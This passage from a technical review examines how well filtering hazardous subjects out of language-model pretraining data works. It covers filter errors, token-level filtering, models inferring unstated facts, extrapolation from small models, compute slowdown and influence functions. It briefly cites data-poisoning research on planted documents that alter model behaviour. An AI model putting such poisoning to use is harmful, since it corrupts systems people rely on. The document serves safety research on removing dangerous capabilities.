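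Rathi and Radford studied labelling errors in their experiments on medical text. They started with their best classifier, which disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and switched some of its decisions at random. Switching one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%:

0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19

They then trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of error. To measure how well the filters worked, they estimated how much less compute an unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss on medical text. The first additional errors reduced the filters' effectiveness the most, and further errors made little difference once the error rate was high.

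If that pattern holds for other subjects, improving an already good filter by a few percentage points of accuracy helps a developer more than improving a poor filter by the same amount. But random switching spreads the missed text evenly, so every medical topic keeps some coverage, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as unusual formats or slang. A filter that does this might remove all the evidence for most facts but almost none for a few. Those few facts could be the ones that matter, yet they would hardly change the average loss over medical text.

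A developer with an inaccurate classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which raises recall but removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tested this too, again with models of up to 521 million parameters. In large enough models, more aggressive filters gave a better balance between ignorance of medicine and knowledge of other subjects. Their explanation is that such a filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left. At any given size, though, aggressive filtering made the models worse overall.

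The same reasoning can count against filtering. A model that learns ordinary subjects from little text may also learn medicine from the few medical texts the filter missed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they suggest that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might acquire a dangerous capability from a few missed samples. They call for experiments above 7 billion parameters.

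Shilov and colleagues share the worry and cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in a training set. In that research, the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and training sets grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, larger training runs will need filters with ever higher recall. The comparison is loose, however, because an attacker writes the planted documents to be as effective as possible and usually wants to teach one simple response, whereas the documents a filter misses are ordinary text about many different things.

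### Filtering words instead of documents

Part of the trade-off between precision and recall comes from filtering whole documents. A long article on the history of a city may contain two paragraphs on how its doctors treated cholera. A document-level filter has to either keep those paragraphs or discard the whole article, while a token-level filter can remove only the medical words and phrases.

This requires a label for every token, which few datasets have. Rathi and Radford created labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They chose 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that produced any response, so that all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" counts as medical,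 not only the last word.

Running this tool over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" may be about medicine or computer security.

They applied the labels in two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical words as context but does not learn to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical word, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form some idea of what the medical words mean. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

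Rathi and Radford compared token-level with document-level filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on corpora from which they had filtered 3% to 50% of all tokens. They measured the loss on medical papers, where they wanted it high, and on biology papers, where they wanted it low. At the same loss on medicine, the models trained with token-level filtering had a lower loss on biology, so token-level filtering had better precision at the same recall. The gap was wider for their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For those models, they estimate that removing tokens slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold and removing documents slowed it about 30-fold.

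Medicine's distinctive vocabulary probably favours this method. The details that make a dangerous procedure work may instead be ordinary words and numbers, such as a temperature or a waiting time, which a classifier has to recognise from context as part of the procedure. Rathi and Radford also concede that their classifier flags tokens about medicine, although the ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine, some of which may look harmless.

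Developers working on other subjects may also lack a tool with suitable features, but coarser labels may be enough. When the researchers gave each token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting token-level classifiers filtered only slightly worse.

The document-level classifier made the worse filter even though it had the higher F1 score, 0.94 against 0.89 for the token-level one. The scores are for different tasks, since one classifier sorts documents and the other sorts words, but they still show that a developer can't choose a filter by F1 score alone.

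In Anthropic's experiment, adding the classifier with the best F1 score slightly raised WMDP scores. The way Chen and colleagues built their test documents may explain much of this. Their harmful examples were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude without the usual refusals, and their harmless examples were Claude's answers to MMLU questions on chemistry and biology. A classifier could separate these two sets of answers very well and still do badly on web pages, which are longer and messier and often mix harmless and harmful material.

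Chen and colleagues suggest another possible cause besides this gap between artificial and real documents. Harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody has written down. Neither cause explains the rise itself, which may be noise. But if the second classifier reviewed only the documents that the first had flagged, as the term "2-step" suggests, it could return some of them to the corpus and could not catch any that the first had missed, so adding it could only lower recall.

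The researchers also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of information the filter was meant to remove. This is evidence that the filter's precision is good. Estimating its recall would require reading documents it had not flagged, and if hazardous text is rare, that means reading thousands of harmless pages to find a few misses.

### Inferring what no document states

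An early sign that models learn from fragments came from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its developers trained it on English web pages, but some of those pages contained a few words of French, such as a quoted saying. Radford, who helped develop GPT-2, recounts with Rathi that this was enough for the model to show a basic command of French when given examples in the prompt. A filter that sorted whole pages by language had classified those pages as English, so GPT-2 learned its French from data the filter missed rather than deducing it from English.

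Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model can learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. They asked because a developer who filters out every statement of a dangerous fact might still leave hints, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. In their best-known experiment, they invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities, including Paris and Tokyo. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a place at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement identified the city.

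The researchers then asked ten fine-tuned models which city the name stood for. On average, the models named the right one 56% of the time. They could also use the answer to choose between typical foods from the right country and from its neighbours, assigning a probability of 57% to the correct food. They did all this without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned on them, that model essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably combined the evidence during training, rather than recalling individual statements and working out the answer when asked.

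In one task, models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips and had to judge whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were inaccurate, but they favored the correct answer in 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and in all 8 of GPT-4. In another task, models were trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from unnamed arithmetic functions. They could often write out a simple function, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. When asked to apply one learned function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%.

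Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. The researchers still thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, because those would require much more complex reasoning. Current models are far more capable, so that judgement may no longer hold.

Later studies extended the finding, mostly to inferences about behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes research in which models fine-tuned to choose the riskier of two options could report that they tended to take risks, although no training example had said so. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers taught GPT-4o descriptions of fictional chatbots and then showed it examples of their replies. For some behaviours, it could sometimes infer which chatbot had written the replies,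 but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then behaved in general as though it were living in that century.

In nearly all these cases, the model had to identify something that it already knew or that was very simple. GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to work out that "City 50337" was another name for Paris to be able to use what it knew about French food. The same goes for the nineteenth century. A model trained without the data on a dangerous procedure has no such knowledge to draw on, and would have to work out the procedure from general principles.

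The number of details also matters. Suppose that a procedure has 20 details that all have to be right, and that a model infers each of them independently with the 56% success rate from the city experiment. Its chance of getting everything right is

0.56^20 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. If it gets each detail right 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Real procedures are more forgiving than this. Some steps tolerate errors, general laboratory training covers others, and a user can try again after a failure. But the calculation shows why success at inferring single facts says little about inferring a whole procedure, and also how quickly the difficulty shrinks as models improve.

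Some details can't be inferred from the remaining text. If a value depends on the peculiarities of one virus strain and somebody found it by trial and error, that text may contain no evidence for it, however capable the model is. O'Brien and colleagues base their case for filtering on such knowledge. They propose that precise scientific and technical facts come from a small subset of documents, so that removing those documents removes the facts. They contrast these facts with tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge and can be picked up from many kinds of text. The later studies of inference mostly concern traits and styles, so they fit that distinction fairly well.

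The results in *Deep Ignorance* also put a limit on how much a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned from text the filter missed or inferred from the rest, since either should have raised its score. On the 1,076 questions where the strong-filter model did not see the options together, it scored 24.4%, with a sampling error of about 2.6 points either way. After correcting for guessing, even a score of 27%, the top of that range, would mean that it knew fewer than 3% of the answers. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, which corresponds to knowing about 15%.

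When the filtered model saw the four options, however, it scored about 10 points above chance. It could evidently still recognise some answers that it could not produce unaided, whether from text the filter missed, from ordinary biology or from the wording of the options. None of these tests let the model reason step by step before answering, as current models routinely do. A model that can recognise a plausible answer may be able to check its own guesses, and longer reasoning lets it make and check more of them.

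## Training small models and extrapolating

A developer who can't afford to train the largest model twice can train smaller ones with and without the data, then extrapolate the results to the largest model's size. These smaller models, called proxy models, follow the same training recipe as the largest model but use far less compute.

The developer trains two models at each of several small sizes, one on the full corpus D and one on the filtered corpus D∖S. The developer then gives all the models the same test, fits a curve to the score differences across sizes, and uses it to predict the difference at the target size.

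Training small models saves a lot of compute because compute grows faster than model size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Many researchers use about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. At that ratio, a model with a tenth of the parameters trains on a tenth of the tokens, so it needs a hundredth of the compute. Training both a filtered and an unfiltered model at a tenth of the target's size would add only 2% to the compute used to train the target.

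One pair of small models would be enough if the data had the same effect at every model size. If the effect changes with size, the developer has to assume that the trend across the small models continues at larger sizes. König and colleagues report many successful extrapolations, mostly of pretraining loss. In one case, the developers of a 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. But several of the studies they cite found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Filtering changes the mix, so the developer has to fit a separate curve to the filtered models.

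### Whether small and large models respond alike

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether a change of training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic methods selected the other four. They measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked, for each test set, whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

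The losses of models with 57 million parameters were highly correlated with those of the largest models, despite using 175 times less compute for training. For models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, the correlations were still high on four of the six test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

A small model's loss can be informative even when its accuracy is not. On HellaSwag and COPA, the smallest models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the largest model. Accuracy changes only when a model's preferred answer changes, whereas loss also changes with small shifts in the probability of the right answer.

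These results support using small models to choose between datasets, but they aren't enough to support a claim about filtering. A correlation shows that the models rank the datasets similarly, but it could be perfect even if every change of data had twice the effect on the large model. The ten datasets also differed from one another far more than a corpus differs from its original version after a filter removes a few percent of it. Of the six test sets, TriviaQA probably comes closest to testing recall of specific facts, which a filter for hazardous knowledge is supposed to prevent.

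Training settings can also affect which dataset looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on the web corpus DCLM and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. They used two similar learning rates, which control how far each update moves the parameters. The original corpus gave a lower loss and better test scores at the lower rate, but the version with less repeated text did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

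To explain the reversal, they consider a single update. Write η for the learning rate, g_train and g_test for the gradients of the training loss and the test loss (the directions in which each rises fastest), and H for the curvature of the test loss. Then

change in test loss ≈ −η (g_test · g_train) + ½ η² (g_trainᵀ H g_train)

The first term depends on how much an update that lowers the training loss also lowers the test loss. This term dominates at a very low learning rate, because the second term contains the learning rate squared (η²). At ordinary learning rates, the second term can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking of two datasets.

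Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, including six versions of a corpus called the Pile, each missing one kind of source. For each dataset, they also trained larger models, of up to 1 billion parameters, with settings tuned to that dataset. The rank correlation between the proxies and a larger model was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with very low ones.

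The remedy should help a developer choose the best of several filters. It is less useful for predicting how much a capability will fall, because a model trained at a very low learning rate learns little of anything, including the hazardous subject. The study also complicates the definition of the counterfactual model, because a developer who filtered the corpus would normally retune the training settings. If an experiment keeps them fixed, part of the difference it measures may come from badly chosen settings rather than from the missing data.

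Some effects of filtering reverse as models grow. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a filter that selects educational web text improved performance on language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another) in 240-million-parameter models but worsened it in 1-billion-parameter models. Its benefit for science questions was stable, at 2.1 points for the smaller models and 2.5 for the larger. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filters meant to improve text quality can help at small scale but do worse than no filtering when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. Neither study removed a hazardous subject, but Mohri's result suggests that discarding harmless text could harm a large model's performance more than small experiments indicate.

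### Compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to compare across model sizes, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Researchers who study filtering therefore often convert them into a compute slowdown, which is how many times less training compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on the removed subject. If the filtered model used compute C and an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with compute U, then

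compute slowdown = C / U

Rathi and Radford found U by plotting their unfiltered models' losses against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and connecting the points with straight lines. This method gave the earlier figures for their 1.8-billion-parameter models, about 30-fold for removing documents and 7,000-fold for removing tokens.

It's easier to picture these figures as model sizes. Since compute grows with the square of the number of parameters under the 20-token rule, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to dividing the parameters by √30:

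1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million

1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million

On medical text, then, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model was about as good as one with 22 million. But the models in the study ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, only about a 900-fold range in compute. Unless Rathi and Radford also used a smaller unfiltered model, such as the 13-million-parameter one whose settings they list, the figure of 7,000 comes from extending the line beyond the measured points, and the measurements themselves show only that the slowdown was more than about 900-fold.

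Small errors in loss also cause large errors in the estimated slowdown. If the unfiltered model's loss falls with training compute C in proportion to C^−0.05, a 1% error in the filtered model's loss changes the estimated slowdown by about 22%, since 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22. A 5% error would change it by a factor of about 2.7.

With both kinds of filtering, the slowdown grew with model size. It also depended on when filtering began. Rathi and Radford found that leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made token filtering about ten times less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters. An extrapolation from models filtered throughout training therefore doesn't apply to a model filtered only in the later stages.

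Roland and colleagues trained models across a wider range of sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is about a ten-thousandfold range in compute. Their corpus was mostly web text and code, with an extra 1% divided equally among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For the filtered models, they kept the virology data and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects, but filtering hardly changed performance on virology and general text.

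One tentative explanation for why filtering affects larger models more is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. A small unfiltered model therefore gains little from papers on nuclear physics that it could not have gained elsewhere. A larger model already has the general features, so more of its improvement comes from learning the subject itself, and a filtered model misses that improvement.

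The slowdowns in this study are not comparable with those in the medical one. Roland and colleagues compared each filtered model with earlier stages of an unfiltered model of the same size, whereas Rathi and Radford used smaller models that had finished training. Roland and colleagues also lowered the learning rate over the last tenth of training, which usually makes the loss drop quickly. The filtered model has had this drop but a partly trained unfiltered model has not, so the filtered model is likely to match a later stage than it otherwise would, which makes the slowdown look smaller. In a preliminary test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues' filtered models matched the unfiltered model at 78% of its training, a slowdown of only about 1.3.

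The upward trend is easier to trust than the individual figures because it appears in both studies. But the largest models, which matter most for extrapolation, were each trained only once. Even the 5-billion-parameter run used only about an eighth of the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for each model in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Other measures of the same trend

Whether filtering becomes more effective as models get larger depends partly on how effectiveness is measured. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters with and without medical text. For document filtering, they removed the most heavily medical documents, totaling 20% of the corpus. They measured how much filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions, and how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's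 loss on such papers.

| Parameters | Extra loss on answers, document filtering | Extra loss on answers, token filtering | Fine-tuning tokens, document filtering | Fine-tuning tokens, token filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 100,000 | 230,000 |

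With document filtering, the extra loss stays about the same across a ninefold range of model sizes, and the amount of fine-tuning needed falls slightly. With token filtering, both rise with model size. The increase at the largest size is hard to interpret, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of the tokens from that model's corpus and 15% for the others.

A constant difference in loss is compatible with a growing slowdown. Suppose that the unfiltered model's loss falls as C^−0.05 and that filtering always adds 0.3. When the unfiltered loss is 3.0, the slowdown is

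(3.3 / 3.0)^20 ≈ 6.7

By the time the unfiltered loss has fallen to 2.5, it is

(2.8 / 2.5)^20 ≈ 9.6

The slowdown has grown by nearly half, although the filter raises the model's loss by exactly as much as before. Anyone who reports that filtering "gets more effective with scale" should therefore say which measure they mean. With document filtering, which developers are more likely to use because it is simpler, the trend appears in Rathi and Radford's slowdowns but not in Glarou and Jaggi's losses.

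### Why a growing slowdown doesn't guarantee safety

Filtered and unfiltered models both improve as they get larger. The slowdown compares the two at the same size, so a growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models are safer.

Suppose that the loss on a hazardous subject falls as C^−0.05 without filtering and as C^−0.03 with it. These exponents are invented for illustration. Compute is in multiples of a small training run at which the two losses are equal. An unfiltered model then matches a filtered one when

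U^−0.05 = C^−0.03

so that

U = C^0.6

compute slowdown = C / U = C^0.4

| Compute of the filtered model (C) | Compute slowdown | Equivalent unfiltered compute (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 251 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 3,981 |

Between the two rows, the slowdown grows about sixfold, but the equivalent unfiltered compute grows sixteenfold. If an unfiltered model becomes dangerous at a compute of 1,000, the smaller filtered model, equivalent to 251, is below that threshold. The larger one, equivalent to 3,981, is well above it, even though its slowdown is greater.

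In this example the filtered model crosses the threshold at C = 100,000, since 100,000^0.6 = 1,000. Filtering has raised the compute needed by a factor of 100. If developers quadrupled their compute every year, filtering would delay the ability by a little over three years. The factor is larger for abilities that take more compute to learn. For one that appears in unfiltered models at C = 1,000,000, it would be 10,000.

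More generally, if the exponents are a without filtering and b with it, then U = C^(b/a), which keeps rising as long as b is above zero. Filtering can keep a model below every threshold only if the loss on the removed subject eventually stops falling. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about precise technical facts suggests that the loss might stop falling, at least for facts that can't be worked out from the remaining text. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models kept improving at a skill despite having little data on it, which suggests that the loss might keep falling for some abilities.

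Small models are poorly suited to showing whether the filtered model's loss levels off or keeps falling. A curve that levels off at a loss of 0.4 can match the filtered model in the example exactly at both C = 10,000 and C = 1,000,000. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the two curves differ by only about 0.3%, which one training run per size could easily miss. Yet with enough compute, the filtered model would outperform any given unfiltered model if its loss keeps falling, but not if it levels off.

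### Abilities that appear only at larger sizes

The worked example also assumes that learning is gradual. If a small model can't learn a subject at all, it will perform the same with or without the data, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the data has no effect. König and colleagues point out that a proxy model can't be used to study an ability if the model is smaller than the size at which that ability first appears.

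In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced this problem under controlled conditions. They wrote short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Since the facts were random, a model could learn them only from the biographies. They then trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on mixtures in which the biographies made up 10% to 40% of the text.

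For a given mixture, the smallest models memorized almost none of the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the size fixed and raised the share of biographies in the mixture. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a larger set of biographies scored near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, and 80% when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump.

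More training did not solve the problem. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model could still reproduce almost none of the facts in them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and its overall loss falls most when it stores whatever improves its predictions most often. General features of language come up far more often than a given person's birthday. The model therefore learns the biographical facts only if it has spare capacity or the biographies are common enough in the corpus.

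Extrapolating from small models can underestimate or overestimate the benefit of filtering. Removing a set of rare papers may have no effect on a small model, even though a large model would have learned them if they had been left in. The experiment then underestimates the benefit. It overestimates the benefit if the filter misses a few hazardous documents that the small model fails to learn but a large one has the capacity to learn.

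Gu and colleagues found that the share of text needed for learning follows a power law in model size, so the jump may be predictable. A developer would still need models below and above the jump to fit the curve. The biographies they trained on were far more common than hazardous text would be, and each fact appeared many times, so the model sizes at which they saw the jump can't be applied directly to weapons knowledge.

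Their results may seem to conflict with those of Khaddaj and colleagues, whose small models were informative even when they performed no better than chance. This is probably because the models had to learn different things. Everyday reasoning draws on patterns found throughout a corpus, and even a tiny model learns some of them. A model either learns a random biographical fact or doesn't, and in the experiment with such facts, both loss and accuracy changed abruptly. Knowledge of a particular laboratory technique probably falls somewhere in between.

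Sudden success can also result from the test itself. A model may steadily improve at each step of a task with many steps but still almost always fail the whole task, as in the earlier calculation with 20 details. Testing each step separately would reveal this progress in small models, but this requires knowing the steps and having a safe way to test them.

### Loss as a stand-in for ability

Most results across model sizes are about loss, because small models do too poorly on tests of useful ability for their scores to be informative. Among Rathi and Radford's models, only those with 1.8 billion parameters did well enough on medical exams.

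This changes how to read the exam results for their largest models. With document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored around chance on the exams, but it did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. An unfiltered model of that size would also have scored close to chance. The slowdown therefore moved the model from just above the point where exam scores begin to rise to below it. A much larger model could have the same 30-fold slowdown and still be far above that point.

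Average loss can also understate the effect of filtering, because it can include many words that filtering barely affects. Roland and colleagues examined short technical sentences word by word and found that removing a subject from the training data raised the loss on a few specialised words, such as "latency" in a sentence about a virus or "fission" in one about nuclear physics, and hardly changed it elsewhere. They picked the sentences as illustrations, but the pattern is what one would expect.

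Consider an invented passage of 1,000 tokens in which 20 tokens carry the critical details. If filtering raises the loss on each of those 20 by 3, the model becomes about 20 times less likely to predict each one correctly (e^3 ≈ 20). The average loss, however, rises by only

20 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.06

If the unfiltered loss is 2.5 and falls as C^−0.05, a filtered loss of 2.56 corresponds to a slowdown of (2.56 / 2.5)^20 ≈ 1.6. A developer who looked only at the slowdown might conclude that the filter had failed, even though the model had lost nearly all the details that mattered.

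The loss that filtering adds can also overstate how much knowledge a model lacks. In the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest document-filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That is about as much text as 16 of the threat-related papers O'Brien and colleagues used for their keyword list, too little to cover all the medicine that the filter removed. More likely, the model quickly picked up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and these account for much of the average loss. Part of the loss that filtering adds may therefore come from unfamiliar wording rather than missing knowledge.

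A filtered model and an unfiltered one with the same loss on the removed subject can still differ in ability. The filtered model is much larger and better at everything else, so it may know fewer facts about the subject but reason better about the ones it knows.

### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge

Medicine is a practical subject for these experiments because it is harmless to study and there are public exams for it. Researchers can also check whether removing medical data weakens a model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Even so, Rathi and Radford had to use web pages selected for educational content, because 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web text did badly on medical tests.

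The medical category includes virology and immunology, which are directly relevant to biological weapons. But it leaves out epidemiology and includes many topics unrelated to weapons, such as medical devices and human physiology. The document classifier labelled 18% of the documents in the corpus as medical. In *Deep Ignorance*, the hazardous documents that the keyword list caught probably made up only about 1% of the corpus.

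An unfiltered model learns common subjects at a smaller size than rare ones, so filtering medicine has a measurable effect in smaller models than filtering weapons knowledge would. But common subjects also come up more often in ordinary text, and a model can learn some medicine from news stories, novels and recipes that mention illness. The details of a dangerous procedure appear in few places, which may make them easier to remove completely.

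The three subjects that Roland and colleagues removed each make up about 0.25% of the corpus, which is closer to the frequency of weapons knowledge. Two of the subjects are security-related, but the researchers removed general published papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, not instructions for causing harm, and they measured only loss.

None of these studies shows how much a very large model could work out from harmless text alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, including how the answer changes with scale. The medical experiments may be a poor guide because much of medicine consists of observed facts, such as which drug treats which disease, that a model can't easily deduce from other subjects. If a weapons-related task depends more on general chemistry, troubleshooting and planning, a larger model could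 make up for more of the missing text than those experiments suggest.

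## How influence functions predict the effect of removing data

Influence functions start from a model trained on all the data and use calculus to predict how its output would change if certain examples had counted for less. Unlike extrapolating from small models, this doesn't require training any models without the data. Researchers can also apply it to the large model itself, without assuming that small models respond to filtering in the same way. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, trace the idea to statistical work by Hampel in 1974, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

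### A weight for every example

Ilyas and Engstrom give each training example a weight that multiplies its loss during training. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the example. If everything else about training stays fixed, the measured output f depends only on the weights. With n examples, the output is f(1, …, 1) for the model trained on everything. For the filtered model, it is the value of f when the documents in S have weight 0 and the rest have weight 1.

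Finding f for a new set of weights normally means training again. But near a point where the value is known, a straight line can approximate the function:

f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

The influence of example i is the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ, evaluated where all the weights are 1. Removing an example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removing S is minus the sum of the influences of its members.

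A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the "model" is their mean, which is 4. With weights, the mean is

f(w) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and its derivative at full weight is (xᵢ − 4) / 5. The influence of the number 10 is therefore 6 / 5 = 1.2, and the influence of the number 4 is zero.

| Numbers removed | Predicted change in the mean | Actual change |
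|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

The error grows from 0.3 to 0.8 as we remove more numbers. The derivative describes the effect of slightly lowering the weight on the number 10 from 1, when the total weight is still close to 5. Removing the number completely reduces the total weight to 4, so each remaining number counts for more.

For a mean, the true change is n / (n − k) times the predicted one, where n is the number of examples in the dataset and k is the number removed. Removing 1% of a large dataset therefore gives an error of about 1%. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of documents, which would give an error of about 9%. A neural network's output can respond to the weights on its training examples far more irregularly than a mean does, so the errors may be much larger.

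Adding up the effects of single removals can also give the wrong answer, even when each effect is known exactly, as the last row of the table shows. Removing 4 on its own doesn't change the mean, but once 10 is gone, removing 4 lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2.0. The same can happen with text when two documents state the same fact.

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) points out that adding up the influences may work reasonably well when examples are removed at random but fail when many closely related ones are removed. A filter for hazardous data removes closely related documents by design.

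Setting the removed documents' weights to zero predicts how a model would behave if it were trained on less text, with nothing replacing those documents. To match the training method of O'Brien and colleagues, who repeated some of the remaining text, a developer would also have to raise the weights of the repeated documents to 2.

### The classical formula

Differentiating a mean is easy, but a language model's output depends on its training data through a long calculation. The classical method gets around this by assuming that training finds the parameters θ with the lowest possible weighted loss. At such a minimum, the loss is flat in every direction, so

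Σ wⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ) = 0

where Lⱼ is the loss on example j and its gradient ∇Lⱼ lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. If wᵢ changes slightly, θ has to shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to wᵢ gives

∇Lᵢ + n H (dθ/dwᵢ) = 0

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Solving for dθ/dwᵢ and applying the chain rule to f gives the effect of removing example i:

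change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

Training on example i keeps the parameters from moving in the direction that would raise its loss, ∇Lᵢ. Removing the example lets them move that way, and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ determines how far. They move farther when the other examples constrain that direction less. The gradient ∇f then converts the change in the parameters into a change in the measured output.

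The formula applies to the mean because the mean is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − xᵢ)². For the number 10, the gradient at θ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and since the output is θ itself, ∇f is also 1. The predicted change is −6 / 5 = −1.2, as before.

Neural networks don't satisfy the formula's assumptions. Many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, so there is no unique minimum and H may have no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money. At that point the loss may still curve downwards in some directions.

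Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G measures the curvature as if the network's outputs depended linearly on its parameters near their final values, which rules out downward curvature. Adding λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number called damping, makes the sum invertible.

This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. The formula now approximates the result of adjusting the finished model for the example's new weight, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. That adjustment doesn't undo the effects the example had early in training. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss the formation of complex mechanisms inside a network and large reorganisations of what it has learned. They checked their estimates against the results of this adjustment because retraining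 would have taken too much computation.

Influence estimates computed at the final parameters can also understate how much an example mattered. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the gradient of the usual loss on a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with probability 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, and the document it learned the fact from may seem to have had almost no influence.

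Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one case, the right document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the usual loss. It ranked first with the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)], which removes the factor 1 − p from the gradient.

### Making the Hessian manageable with EK-FAC

A large model's Hessian is too big to store. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Most methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. The crudest, Grad-Dot, leaves it out and takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the training example's gradient.

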